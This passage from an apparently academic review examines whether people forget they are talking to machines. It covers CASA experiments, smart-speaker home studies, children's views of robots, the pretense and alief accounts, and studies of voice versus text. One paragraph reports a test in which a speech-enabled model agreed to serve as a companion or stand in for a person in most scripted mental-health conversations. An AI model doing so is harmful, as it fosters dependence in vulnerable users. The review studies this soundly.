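The inference to mindlessness is the weakest step, because Nass and Moon rule out two explanations and accept a third when there are more than three. People can respond out of habit or feeling while staying aware of the relevant fact, as when a cinema audience flinches at a hand shooting out of the dark but still knows it is watching a screen. People may also play along knowingly, as they do with a puppet. Lombard and Xu, who want to extend CASA to newer technology, include both mindless anthropomorphism and a "mindful" kind, in which the user consciously attributes human traits to the machine.

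To show that inattention causes these social responses, researchers would have to vary attention. If Nass and Moon are right, distracting people should make them respond more socially, and reminding them of the machine should make them respond less. Lee (2010) tested distraction with a computer that flattered its users. People liked it better than a computer that made neutral comments, but they also grew suspicious of its claims and dismissed its answers more often. The suspicion disappeared when they had a second task to do at the same time. Distraction made people less critical of what the computer told them, which is a concern for anyone who talks to an assistant while driving. But people would be suspicious of a human flatterer too, so the distracted participants may have lost their guard against flattery in general while remaining just as aware that they were dealing with a machine.

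In the experiment with 40 participants, a demonstration reminded people that the voices were artificial, and they still responded socially. Nass's account allows for this, because he held that the responses are so deeply rooted that only continuous reminders would suppress them. The effect of a single demonstration would then wear off as soon as the voices started again. That is possible, but it leaves the theory with little support on this point, because CASA experiments did not track what participants had in mind from moment to moment. The experiments show that people can respond socially to a voice while able to say that it is a machine, but not whether they had stopped thinking about the machine when they responded.

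### Whether people are addressing the programmer

Users may be thinking of a person, which would make the whole effect unremarkable. Someone wrote the tutor's praise of itself, and a participant who judges the tutor leniently may be trying to be kind to that writer.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, ran two studies to test whether people respond to the computer itself, as the researchers proposed, or to a programmer they imagine behind it. In the first, everyone had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some participants that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the programmers who wrote its software. If computer users picture a programmer anyway, the description should make no difference. The two groups responded differently, so the participants who heard "computer" cannot all have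 been thinking of a programmer by default.

This is a good argument against the programmer hypothesis as a general explanation, but it is weaker evidence that users don't think of people at all. Users who already had a vague idea of people behind the machine may still respond differently when told to think of a programmer, because the instruction may make that idea more vivid.

The computers of the 1990s were self-contained boxes. Hong and Sundar (2011) found that when people used cloud computing, in which the software runs on a company's remote machines, they judged the system more by the company that provided it. Today's voice assistants also run mostly on remote machines. Thinking of the company would help a user who confides in a voice assistant, because it would remind her that her words may leave a record. On this view, the worry is a user who responds only to the voice and thinks of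 nobody behind it, as Sundar and Nass believed people normally do.

### Whether the effect has faded

For nearly 30 years, nobody repeated the original politeness experiment exactly. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, did so with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She followed the original script, including its claims about American teenagers, but left out the group that answered on paper. The two groups in the first study gave average ratings of 5.6 and 4.5, while both of hers averaged 5.7. The answers given on the tutoring computer were no more uniform than the others, so they showed no sign of white lies either.

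The original comparison involved about ten people per group, and its reported statistics imply a gap of roughly 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of manners. Heyselaar's experiment, with samples of 74 and 58, found a gap of −0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation either way. It could have missed a small effect, but not one close to the original size.

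Heyselaar attributes the difference to whether the machine was still an "emergent technology". The Stanford students of the early 1990s used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and praised itself was new to them. She argues that people now know such machines too well to respond to them socially. In support, she sorts earlier studies by how new the technology was. Researchers found social responses to a talking car navigation system in 2005, to a lost robot in 2016 and to Alexa in 2020. Others found none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. She adds that people who talked to the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks found it less likable and less believable each time.

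The sorting by novelty is not very convincing. Chatbots were hardly familiar to most people in 2003, and by 2020 Alexa had been on sale for about five years. Without a measure of novelty that is independent of the result, almost any pattern could fit. Mitsuku's users may instead have discovered how limited it was. The failed replication also has a possible statistical explanation. With ten people per group, only a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations or more counts as statistically significant, so a small study that finds an effect will tend to exaggerate it. The effect may have been modest even in 1994, with no need for novelty as an explanation.

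Heyselaar also suggests that participants who assume all computers are connected may have expected the tutoring computer to see answers typed on the other one, and so been polite on both. Her averages fit this idea fairly well, since both match the "polite" figure from the original study and neither matches the "honest" figure of 4.5. Comparing raw ratings across three decades and two countries proves little, but it suggests that participants can be polite even when their ratings don't differ between computers.

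*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers socially, while older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still do. It attributes the gap to familiarity dulling people's response to social cues from computers. Yet people in their forties will have used computers for most of their lives, so hours of use can't explain the gap. Growing up with machines that behave socially might explain it. If so, the effect was real and fades as one generation replaces another.

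This evidence doesn't settle the matter for voice, because Heyselaar repeated the text experiment and, like the original researchers, deliberately left out all sound. Nobody appears to have repeated the spoken version, or the experiment with two voices in one computer, on a current assistant. The closest modern evidence is Jones and Zellou's tutor study, in which accent affected people's judgments but gender did not. *The Media Equation*'s claim that all people respond this way to all media is no longer tenable, but it is still tenable that some features of a voice can affect some listeners' judgments of a machine.

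### Scripts for talking to machines

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) proposed a revision of CASA that does not depend on novelty. In psychology, a "script" is a learned sequence of behavior that people follow without working it out each time, such as what to do and say in a restaurant. Nass and Moon assumed that people had scripts only for dealing with other people, and that they applied these to computers. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarizes the revision as saying that people now meet talking machines more often, for longer and with more technical knowledge, and develop "human-media" scripts from these encounters that replace the human ones.

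A person who says "timer, ten minutes" to a kitchen speaker, with no greeting or thanks, is following such a script. She would not speak to a cook that way. Her behavior suits a machine, but she may be no more mindful than the people who were polite to Nass's tutor, because she can act from habit without thinking about what the speaker is. On this account, neither courtesy nor curtness is a reliable sign of attention. A user can also act sensibly on the knowledge that an assistant is a machine without thinking about it, as when she checks any figure it gives her out of long habit.

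Under the revision, the form of the machine's speech matters. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that CASA will hold for large language models, partly because they are still new and partly because they give richer social cues than desktop computers. Lombard and Xu class a human-sounding voice as a "primary" cue, which is enough by itself to make people respond socially, and a machine-sounding voice as a "secondary" cue, which is not.

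Years of giving Siri or Alexa short commands may have taught people a script for talking to machines that sound flat and respond only after the user finishes speaking. When an assistant hesitates, murmurs and laughs, people may no longer think to use that script, and those who stopped treating machines like people long ago may start again.

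## What users take voice assistants to be, and whether social talk shows a lapse

Many people learned how to talk to a machine by using a smart speaker at home. Researchers have studied what owners call these speakers, how they talk to them and what they believe about them. The owners all know that the speaker is a machine, so the studies bear on whether they keep that fact in mind and apply it, not whether they know it.

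### "She" and "it"

Purington and colleagues (2017) examined how reviewers referred to the Amazon Echo, the speaker that runs Alexa, in a small number of customer reviews. Reviewers used personal pronouns such as "she" about as often as object pronouns such as "it". Those who lived with others, or who described sociable exchanges with the device, were more likely to refer to it as they would a person.

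The pronoun someone uses for a voice assistant is weak evidence of what they take it to be. Amazon gave Alexa a woman's name and voice, so "she" is the easiest word for it. In *“Phantom Friend” or “Just a Box with Information”*, Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) put Echo speakers in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 who had never used a voice assistant, and interviewed them over three weeks. One woman called the device "her" in front of a visitor because she knew that saying "Alexa" would switch it on. She said "it" when she described how the device made her laugh in the mornings.

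How participants saw the device could change from moment to moment. A 71-year-old woman could think of it as a person while it was answering her, but said that "when it's sitting there it's doing nothing. It's just an object". Views also shifted over the three weeks. One man spoke of a companion at first but ended by calling the device a good object to have, while a woman who had felt odd talking to a machine came to call it an invisible friend. Her change runs against Heyselaar's suggestion that social responses fade as the novelty wears off, though three weeks may be too short for that to happen.

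The woman who had avoided the word "Alexa" was 75 and lived alone. She called the device a "phantom friend" and said that when it talked, "I don't see a box". This is about the closest the home studies come to a report of lapsed attention. But she also said she knew it was not a real person, and she sometimes pictured the face of a relative she missed to go with the voice. Someone who deliberately imagines a face for a voice presumably has some sense that it lacks one. She also gave this account afterwards, to researchers whose automated calls had asked her every day how she was using the device.

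### A smart speaker at the dinner table

Recordings show what people do with a speaker when nobody is interviewing them. Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life*, gave five households an Echo for a month. A second device saved audio from the minute before and the minute after anyone said "Alexa". The recordings contain more than six hours of talk, including 883 requests to the speaker.

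One close analysis covers a family's Mother's Day dinner. The mother tries to start a music quiz while telling her son to eat. Her husband asks the others a question in the pause between their daughter's "Alexa" and her command. When the speaker stays silent for five seconds, the daughter remarks that "she" didn't like that, then rewords the command. Later the mother tells the speaker to "set us a family quiz", and it replies that it can't find the answer to her question. Nobody points out that she hadn't asked one, though they might have if a person had said this. The family instead reword the command, once by dropping "us" and once by adding "please".

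Porcheron and colleagues conclude that the device is "fundamentally not treated as a conversationalist". The daughter talks about it as if it had likes and dislikes, but she responds to its silence as she might to a remote control that didn't work. The psychology magazine In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes treating AI like a person as a "coping strategy" for dealing with systems too opaque to understand. "She didn't like that" may just be a quick way to say that a command failed. The boy's "please" is harder to interpret, since it could have been manners, a joke or another attempt to find wording that worked.

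The family had owned the speaker for only about a week, and the Echo could then do little more than take commands. The recordings show that a voice and a woman's name are not enough to make people converse with a device, but they can't show how the same family would treat an assistant that follows what they say and asks questions about it.

### Speaking so that a machine can hear

People also change how they speak when they address a device. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, compared how American adults and children talked to a smart speaker and to a real person. Speech Technology's *Not-So-Natural Language* (2024) reports that both groups drew out their speech and raised their pitch for the device, and that the children raised theirs more. Adults often speak louder and more slowly to technology, much as they do in a noisy room.

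This is good evidence that the user is still treating the device as a machine. People make these changes when they expect the listener to have trouble hearing. Since they make them for the smart speaker and not for the person, they must be relying on an estimate of what the device can do as they talk. They do this without being reminded by a question about what they are talking to. A user who says "please, Alexa" slowly and loudly is being polite while still adjusting her speech for a machine.

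Children have particular reason to make the effort. Speech Technology cites one study in which a voice assistant responded correctly to only half the queries from children aged 5 to 10, and another in which the best speech recognition system accurately transcribed 18 percent of what children around age 5 said.

The evidence has two limits. A raised voice shows only that the speaker expects to be misheard. She may still forget that the machine keeps a record, or that it can sound confident and be wrong. Speakers also adjust less when the exchange is going well. In the Davis study, people lengthened their speech and raised their pitch when they had to correct an error, and did less of both when communication went smoothly. An assistant that seldom mishears will give its users little reason to speak carefully. If they stop, they may have forgotten that it is a machine or just noticed that it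 rarely mishears them. Either could also explain the fuller sentences that Yelp's callers now use.

### What children believe

Some users may hold false beliefs about the machine, which is different from forgetting true ones. In *The Minds of Machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) asked 127 American children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa, a Roomba robot vacuum and the humanoid robot Nao. The children attributed some features of a living agent to each machine, and the older children attributed fewer.

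Older children can still be unsure whether a machine that talks well is alive. Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 participants aged 9 to 15 spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot 120 centimeters tall that spoke fluent English in a man's voice. Almost all returned its handshake and hug. Afterwards, 60 percent said that Robovie had feelings, and 89 percent said that a person could sell it. At least 49 percent therefore thought that it had feelings but, unlike a person, could be sold. Asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14 percent said yes, 48 percent said no and 38 percent would not commit themselves. One child explained that "he's half living, half not".

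Robovie had a body, and hidden operators helped it converse better than a machine of the time could have alone. Current voice systems can converse that well without operators, so the result is more relevant to them than it was to the assistants of 2012.

In a survey by the Barna Group, a polling company, one in five American adults who use digital assistants felt that these tools might be capable of emotions. Reminding these users that Alexa is a machine would change little, because they think some machines may have emotions.

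### Social talk as pretense

Most adults who chat with a smart speaker do not believe that it has feelings. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of someone, like a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy, and they count Siri and Alexa as depictions too. On this account, people who chat with a smart speaker have not forgotten that it is a machine.

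A depiction can be seen in three ways. Michelangelo's *David* is a piece of Carrara marble, a statue of a man, and David himself preparing to fight Goliath. A visitor can describe it in any of these ways without being confused. Similarly, an Echo is a plastic box with a loudspeaker, a device that produces a woman's voice, and a helpful woman called Alexa. A user who says "she" is funny and "it" needs plugging in has switched from one view to another.

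People engage with a depicted character while appreciating that it is only depicted. When Hamlet stabs Polonius, the audience is horrified, but nobody tries to get help for the actor. A film or play takes its audience into another world, whereas a puppet or an assistant brings a character into the user's own room, where the user has to act alongside it.

The best evidence for this account is how fast people switch between responding to a machine socially and treating it as a machine. Clark and Fischer describe a robot that served water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. One of them lifted her glass and answered "Cheers", though the robot had no arms and could not raise a glass itself. Then she laughed and spoke to her companions in Danish, which would have been rude in front of a foreign guest. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, switched in a similar way on an online forum.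 Some called it a pal or part of the family, yet 75 percent of the posts contained words like "battery", "toy" or "computer".

Clark and Fischer also point out that not everyone responds socially to robots. In one experiment, Aibo greeted people and asked how they were. One participant replied "Okay, good, and how are you?", while another waited two seconds and said "Go straight." Across studies, 97 percent of people returned a greeting from Robovie, 78 percent from a robot in a concert hall lobby, and 40 percent from a robotic wheelchair. Clark and Fischer infer that Reeves and Nass were wrong to claim that social responses are automatic. But these robots met different people in different places, and someone can feel an automatic urge to return a greeting and suppress it, which weakens the inference.

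If the pretense account is right, chatting with Alexa is no more a lapse than crying at a play. But users may not have the machine in mind as they chat. A theatergoer knows she is watching actors without constantly thinking about it, and this tacit knowledge shows in what she doesn't do, such as run onto the stage. The pretense account therefore predicts that users will still act on their knowledge that Alexa is a machine, but not whether they will be thinking about it.

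### Objections to the pretense account

In one of the replies published alongside the theory, *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, Malle and Zhao (2023) say it mixes two claims, that robots are depictions and that people think of them as depictions. Only the second is relevant to users' awareness. A toddler may mistake a puppet for a live animal even when its maker plainly intended it as a depiction.

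Other commentators thought the second claim was false, and that people may see robots as real social agents with fewer abilities and weaker moral rights than humans. This view also fits the woman who said "Cheers" and then spoke Danish, since people talk in front of babies and dogs without expecting them to understand, and babies and dogs are not depictions of anything. *The Dorian Gray Refutation* objects that the theory is too vague to test and that no data yet show whether it predicts anything.

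*Who's there* raises a different objection. It argues that people also play social roles and have limited social abilities, so depiction can't be what sets robots apart. An example in Clark and Fischer's article suggests an answer. Clark once telephoned a hotel in California and reached a reservations clerk in South Dakota, near where Clark grew up. They paused the booking to chat about home. The clerk was playing a role for her employer, but she had a life outside it and could step out of the role. Clark and Fischer add that few robots can make small talk. That was a fair way to tell them apart from people in 2023, but even though there is still nobody behind the role, a current voice model will also leave the booking to talk about South Dakota.

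*On depicting social agents* (2023), Clark and Fischer's reply to their critics, discusses the realism of robots, anthropomorphism and the traits that people attribute to machines. Of these, realism matters most for voice. Their original article lists metal and plastic parts, sensors, and "speech that sounds artificial" as signs that a robot is an artifact. A voice on the telephone has no visible parts, and the newest synthetic voices no longer sound artificial. A person can appreciate a depiction only if something shows that it is one. Where the machine is announced, the app or device still shows this, but only at the start of the conversation, whereas a puppet's seams are visible throughout.

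### Automatic responses at odds with belief

The philosopher Tamar Gendler offers a different explanation of how people can know one thing and act as if another were true. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), she considers tourists on a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. They believe the glass will hold them, or they would not have stepped onto it, yet they tremble. Gendler calls the state behind the trembling an "alief", an automatic, habitual response to how things appear that evidence does little to change. A user of a voice assistant might likewise believe the voice is software but have an alief that someone is there whom it would be unkind to ignore.

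An alief, an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes, resembles mindlessness but does not require a lapse of attention. A tourist crossing a glass walkway can think about the strength of the glass the whole way and still tremble. An alief would explain why listeners in one experiment on synthetic speech kept responding to several voices as if to several speakers, just after a demonstration that the voices were artificial. It also differs from pretense, which people can stop when they like.

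Deliberate pretense and automatic response can occur together. Clark and Fischer accept that fluent speakers process speech automatically, and that they must do so immediately because the sounds fade, whereas readers set their own pace. A user might choose to play along with Alexa and also feel an involuntary warmth towards the voice.

Alief is easy to invoke after the fact because it fits almost any gap between what people say and what they do. To test it, researchers would have to predict which voices produce the response, then show that the response persists when users have a good reason to suppress it. If it does, this matters in practice, because a calm voice could make advice feel sound even to someone who knows the calm is synthetic.

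### A category between person and thing

Kahn and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion from answers like those about Robovie. They suggest that people are coming to see talking machines as a new kind of thing, neither living nor lifeless. If so, a child who says that Robovie has feelings and is for sale would not be contradicting themselves.

Clark and Fischer reject the new category as unnecessary, because people have spent thousands of hours with depictions and already know how to think about them. They attribute the children's answers to ambiguous questions. "Robovie" can mean the machine or the character, so a child may sensibly answer that the character has feelings and that the machine is for sale. More precise questions could settle this, such as whether "the machine that plays Robovie" has feelings. If children said no, Clark and Fischer would be right about them, but if they still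 hesitated, the new category would look more plausible.

The evidence from older adults gives some support to both sides. One of them refused to choose between person and object and said, "I think of it as that's Alexa." But Pradhan and colleagues found that most of them switched between seeing the device as a person and seeing it as an object, depending on whether it was answering, whether it was in the same room and how lonely they felt.

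If the new category is real, a user could keep "this is Alexa" in mind throughout a conversation without ever thinking "this is a machine", and she might be no worse off. Her beliefs about things like Alexa, such as whether they can keep a secret, would matter instead, and those could be wrong even if she kept them in mind the whole time.

### Four hard cases

Five of the seven older adults said "please" or "thank you" to Alexa. One of them explained that her mother had raised her to say thank you, and that it came naturally. She was describing a habit, so pretense doesn't explain her behavior well, though it may explain why someone wishes Alexa good night with a smile. In the Barna survey, one in three people felt they were doing something wrong if they used an unkind tone with AI. That could reflect alief, a belief that AI deserves some consideration, or a wish not to become an unkind person.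 None of these explanations requires users to have forgotten that they are talking to a machine.

Swearing can be a sign of awareness. Someone who curses at Alexa but would never insult a shop assistant is relying on the fact that Alexa can't be hurt. Insults can also be part of a pretense. In *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner*, the psychologist John Suler (2017) describes seating a new Echo as a guest at the head of the family dinner table, about eight inches from the wall, as the instructions suggested. He seems to have been pretending while remembering that it was a device, and someone who can pretend to host a device can also pretend to quarrel with it. Hesitating before insulting it would look more like alief, since there is nobody to offend. A user who believed in the new category might also hesitate, but would have a reason to, and might well decide against the insult.

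Withholding a secret looks like the most prudent of the four, but whether it is depends on whom the user is hiding it from. Suppose a man stops talking about his debts when he notices that the speaker's light is on. He is applying what he knows about the machine if he is thinking of the company that runs it, but not if he is embarrassed in front of the voice. Switching off the recording would show which, because he would then speak freely only if the company was his concern. Clark and Fischer expect people to look past the character to whoever is responsible for it, as they would claim damages from a robot's owner and not from the robot. But they concede that the people who control a robot are hidden in a way that a puppeteer is not, and that some users may have no idea who they are. The woman who tells ChatGPT about her marriage could knowingly be playing along with a sympathetic character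 and still not think of OpenAI.

A user who grieves when a company discontinues a voice she has talked to for years does not necessarily take it for a person. People can feel real sadness about a character they know is fictional. When psychologists showed 150 women a funeral scene from the film *Steel Magnolias*, about 20 percent cried, and presumably none of them thought that the actress Sally Field had lost a daughter. The user of a voice has also lost something real, because the conversations took place even if the character was fictional. One of the older adults, who missed having someone to say good night to her, valued hearing it from Alexa. Her grief at losing that would involve no mistake, whether or not it was wise to depend on it. But if she worried that the discontinued voice was now lonely or in pain, she would be attributing an inner life to it. Pretense could explain that worry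 only if it vanished when she stopped to think.

### Interrupting the conversation

Suppose somebody stops a user in the middle of a conversation and asks, "What are you talking to?" The accounts make these predictions.

| Account | Her answer | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretense | "A machine", without surprise | She can drop the game or resume it, as she likes |
| Alief | "A machine", without surprise | The response continues even if she tries to stop it |
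| New category | Hesitation, or "It's Alexa" | Further thought does not settle the matter |
| Mindlessness | "A machine", perhaps with a start | She behaves less socially for as long as the reminder lasts |

Three of the four accounts predict that a user will give the same answer when asked what the assistant is, so surveys with this question have settled little. The accounts differ on how quickly and calmly she will answer and what she will do next.

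Hardly anyone seems to have directly measured what users are thinking while they talk to a machine. Pradhan and colleagues asked people afterwards. Porcheron and colleagues recorded what people said, which shows their thoughts only indirectly, and the Davis researchers measured the sound of their voices. Hortensius and Wiese (2023), in their comment on Clark and Fischer, call for evidence from both behavior and the brain about how people construe robots. Voice makes users' thoughts harder to study because people who are already talking can't also say their thoughts aloud, as they could while typing to a chatbot.

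Researchers who study mind-wandering interrupt people at unpredictable moments and ask what they were just thinking. This method could be adapted to voice assistants. The question would have to leave out the word "machine", and only the first interruption would be fully reliable, because after it the user would start to wonder what the researchers were looking for. An experiment would therefore need many people, each interrupted once. Some would talk to a lifelike voice, some to a robotic one, and some would exchange text.

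A user who doesn't mention that the assistant is a machine may still know it. People who talk to a friend don't keep thinking that the friend is human. The user should remember the fact when it makes a difference, for instance just after the assistant has asked about her health or contradicted something she knows. If users of the lifelike voice thought of the machine less often than the others at those moments, and went on to disclose more or give way more easily, the voice would have eroded both their attention to the fact and their use of it. If they thought of it less often but were just as careful, the voice would have eroded only their attention.

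## Whether voice and bodies add anything to text

Researchers have not yet interrupted users in this way, but they have compared what people think of a machine when they hear it and when they read it. Many of these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the voice, because people say different things when they speak than when they type. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), people argued with an AI about business questions, such as what Netflix should prioritize. Those who spoke used more words and covered a wider range of ideas than those who typed, though their ideas were no more original. An AI that has more to respond to will give different replies. If the speakers had also come to trust it more, either the voice or the different replies could have been the cause.

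Voice may also change how the machine behaves, though one test showed no clear difference. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) describes running a speech-enabled model through 38 scripted conversations, in both audio and text. Late in each script, the user asked the model to stay around as a companion or to stand in for a person. The model accepted in 58 percent of the audio conversations and 63 percent of the written ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Other models might respond differently in the two formats.

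Designers also tend to combine a voice with other humanlike features. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) gave a self-driving car a recorded human voice and a name, Iris. People trusted it more than a self-driving car with neither, but the name may have contributed. Researchers can better isolate the effect of voice by giving everyone the same words and varying only whether people read or hear them.

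### The same words, read and heard

In *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, Schroeder and Epley (2016) ran four experiments in which people guessed whether a human or a computer had composed a script. Participants were more likely to guess a human if they heard a human voice speak the script than if they read it, even when a computer had generated it. Those who watched a person perform the script in a subtitled video without sound were no more likely to guess a human than those who read it.

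When psychologists ask what separates humans from other things, most people name the abilities to think and feel, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley teaches. Schroeder and Epley argue that a voice makes thinking and feeling audible. A speaker may slow down over a difficult idea or change pitch when moved, while a reader sees only the words. Their last experiment supports this explanation. When the voice lacked natural variation in pace and intonation, hearing the words no longer made people more likely to guess that they came from a human.

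These guesses measure how well listeners recognize a text's author, not its speaker. The voices belonged to real people. A listener who hears someone sound thoughtful can reasonably assume that the thoughts are the speaker's own, and she is wrong only because the speaker is reading a script. A speech-to-speech system both composes and speaks its words. If its intonation is natural, she could make the same assumption even though no human wrote or spoke the words.

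The result with flat voices may help explain why judges recognized the speech systems of 2025, which had weak rhythm and intonation, as machines more easily than they did text chatbots.

### A synthetic voice added to written answers

Most users of voice assistants know from the start that they are using a machine. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn and colleagues tested whether a synthetic voice changes what people think of a system they know is a computer. Their 2,165 American participants clicked a button to ask 20 prepared questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Half got the answers as text, and the other half got the same text while a female voice from Google's text-to-speech service read it aloud. The researchers simulated the system using prepared answers, so participants could not ask any other questions.

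At the end, participants rated the system on five scales, such as "machine-like" to "human-like", which the researchers combined into an anthropomorphism score. The voice raised this score, with a coefficient of 0.36. Judging from the reported statistics, the groups differed by about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is small. A randomly chosen listener would have a higher score than a randomly chosen reader about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the voice had no effect.

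Some of that gap may reflect how the voice sounded rather than any belief that it had a mind. The scales include "fake" to "natural" and "artificial" to "lifelike", and a listener could choose "natural" just because the voice sounded fairly natural. Ratings on the "unconscious" to "conscious" scale would be more informative, but Cohn and colleagues report only the combined score.

Participants also rated the accuracy of each answer. Reading an answer aloud can't make it more accurate, so these ratings bear on application. The voice raised the ratings, with a coefficient of 0.1 on a log-odds scale. Under the usual coding, a typical participant would call an answer "completely accurate" about 38 percent of the time with the voice and 33 percent without it. The effect was about half as large for questions about medication.

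The accuracy result is less certain than it looks. Its reported standard error is seven to ten times smaller than those for two other questions, even though the same people rated the same answers and their accuracy ratings varied about as much as their other ratings. The standard error was probably miscalculated. If it were similar to the others, the effect would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

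The two other questions asked how risky it would be to rely on an answer that turned out to be wrong, and whether the participant would check the answer elsewhere. The voice had no detectable effect on either, or on how trustworthy people found the system overall. People who gave the system higher anthropomorphism scores also found it more trustworthy, but this doesn't show that making a system seem human increases trust, because people who like a system may rate it well on everything, and one of the five anthropomorphism scales ran from "incompetent" to "competent".

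Cohn and colleagues also varied the wording, so that some answers began "Here's what I found" and others "Here's what the system found". The word "I" did not raise the anthropomorphism score. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but did the opposite for answers about careers.

Synthetic speech can affect people even when they are communicating with another person. Jensen and colleagues (2000) found that pairs of people communicating through computers cooperated better when a synthesizer spoke their messages than when they exchanged text. Because both partners were human, forgetting that a partner is a machine cannot explain the difference. Some of what a voice adds to a chatbot may likewise be a general effect of speech.

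### Conversations with a future self

A voice might matter more in a real conversation than in 20 prepared answers. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 92 people in the United States talk for seven to ten minutes with an AI that played them 30 years older. The language model Claude 4 generated the older self's memories from a life story the participant had written. One group exchanged text with their future selves, another heard them speak in a clone of the participant's own voice, and a third saw an aged portrait of themselves that moved its lips as it spoke. The control group talked to a neutral voice with a neutral face.

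People who met their future selves felt more connected to them afterwards than the control group did. Adjusted for starting scores, the advantage was 0.60 points for text, 0.76 for voice and 0.74 for the avatar, and the differences among the three could be due to chance. Trust, persuasiveness and engagement also did not differ significantly between groups. Text had a slightly higher average realism rating than voice or the avatar.

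Albrecht and colleagues conclude that a compelling conversation matters more than its form. That is plausible, but with 23 people in each group, their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. It would usually have missed an effect as small as the one Cohn and colleagues found, so the two results do not conflict. The experiment is evidence against a very large advantage for voice, even when the voice is a copy of the user's own.

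People talked about different things in each condition. Careers, business and advice made up 53 percent of the messages in the text condition. Reflections on life and the future made up 19 percent of messages in text, 26 percent in voice and 31 percent with the avatar. These are shares of messages, not people, so a few talkative participants could have produced much of the difference.

If the difference is real, it matters for what users disclose. Someone who goes from discussing her savings to discussing whether her life has gone well is likely to reveal more about herself, even if she remembers throughout that she is talking to a machine. The difference also makes the similar outcomes harder to interpret, because the change of topic may have cancelled out an effect of voice itself.

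### A partner that talked too much

In one experiment, a voice made people feel less close to a machine. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) describes how 38 people played Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with an AI partner. Explainable AI (XAI) aims to make a system's behavior understandable to its users. Here, the partner announced what it was about to do, such as putting an onion in a pot. Fourteen players saw the announcements in a bar at the bottom of the screen, ten heard the same words from their browser's speech synthesizer, and the other fourteen got no explanations.

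Afterwards, players rated their bond with the partner on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.65 for the silent partner, 4.26 for the one that wrote and 3.23 for the one that spoke. One player wrote of the silent partner, "I think we became friends." The players who heard speech also rated their partner the least human-like, though that difference could be due to chance. They found the game no more mentally demanding than the players who saw text did, so the voice does not seem to have overloaded them.

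Fernandes and Sardinha think people treat a teammate's spoken announcement as a commitment. When a person says she is fetching a plate, the others plan around it. This agent had no plan and chose its task again at every step of the game, so it could announce one thing and then do another. Players who heard it talk expected it to do what it said and were disappointed. One had imagined that "the AI and I would become more synchronized", but felt that it got in the way more with every round.

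Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Several players in the text group hardly noticed the announcements, and one saw them only in the last of four rounds. A text player who did pay attention complained that the agent kept announcing one task and doing another. The voice may have mattered only because it was hard to miss, in which case flashing the same text in the middle of the screen would have had a similar effect. The voice also varied with the player's browser, and a poor one may itself have annoyed people. Ten players is also a very small sample.

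By contrast, Krantz and colleagues (2022) found in an experiment that a robot's mistakes reduced people's trust in it when it was silent but not when it talked. The two results are compatible if speech reassures people until it draws attention to the failure. Researchers could test this by giving the cooking agent's voice to an agent that sticks to its plans. If Fernandes and Sardinha are right, players should feel closer to it.

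If the researchers' explanation holds, voice made these players feel less like partners by making the agent's lack of a plan more obvious, and it did not erode their awareness that the agent was a machine.

### Bodies and faces

A human-like body might make a talking machine seem more like a person. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of body and voice. In the study, 800 people recruited online watched a three-minute video of a woman planning a vacation with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot with lights in its eyes and mouth. It followed the same script in every video, with one of four voices: an older synthetic voice, a newer AI-generated one, a man's real voice, or his voice edited to sound robotic. Some viewers found the edited voice unclear or unpleasant, so the researchers left it out of their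 main results.

By the reported statistics, the voice accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in how human-like Otto seemed, and the body for about 1 percent. The older synthetic voice seemed the least human-like, while the newer one seemed almost as human-like as the real man's voice. The voice also affected how animated, likeable and safe Otto seemed, but the body did not.

Surprisingly, the body's one effect was that viewers rated the robot as less human-like than the plain speaker. Haresamudram and colleagues suggest that a humanoid body leads people to expect human abilities that the robot then fails to show. This resembles the explanation for the cooking agent, and in both cases the researchers inferred the expectations without measuring them. Haresamudram and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Luo and colleagues in which robots with voices seemed more human-like than voices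 alone, so the robot's design may matter.

Neither voice nor body significantly changed how much viewers trusted Otto, whether the questions were about human qualities like integrity or qualities of a tool like reliability. Otto booked the trip successfully in every video, which may have mattered more to viewers than how it sounded. They also only watched someone else use it. Still, the study shows that a more realistic voice can make a machine seem more human without making people trust it more.

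The robot might have made a stronger impression in person. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, reviewed 33 experimental works that compared robots in the room with robots on a screen and with animated characters. Robots were more persuasive and made a better impression when they were in the room. People responded in much the same way to robots on a screen and to animated characters. Li concludes that physical presence matters more than a physical body. A smart speaker on the kitchen table might therefore have an advantage over the same voice in a phone app, though the review did not cover speakers.

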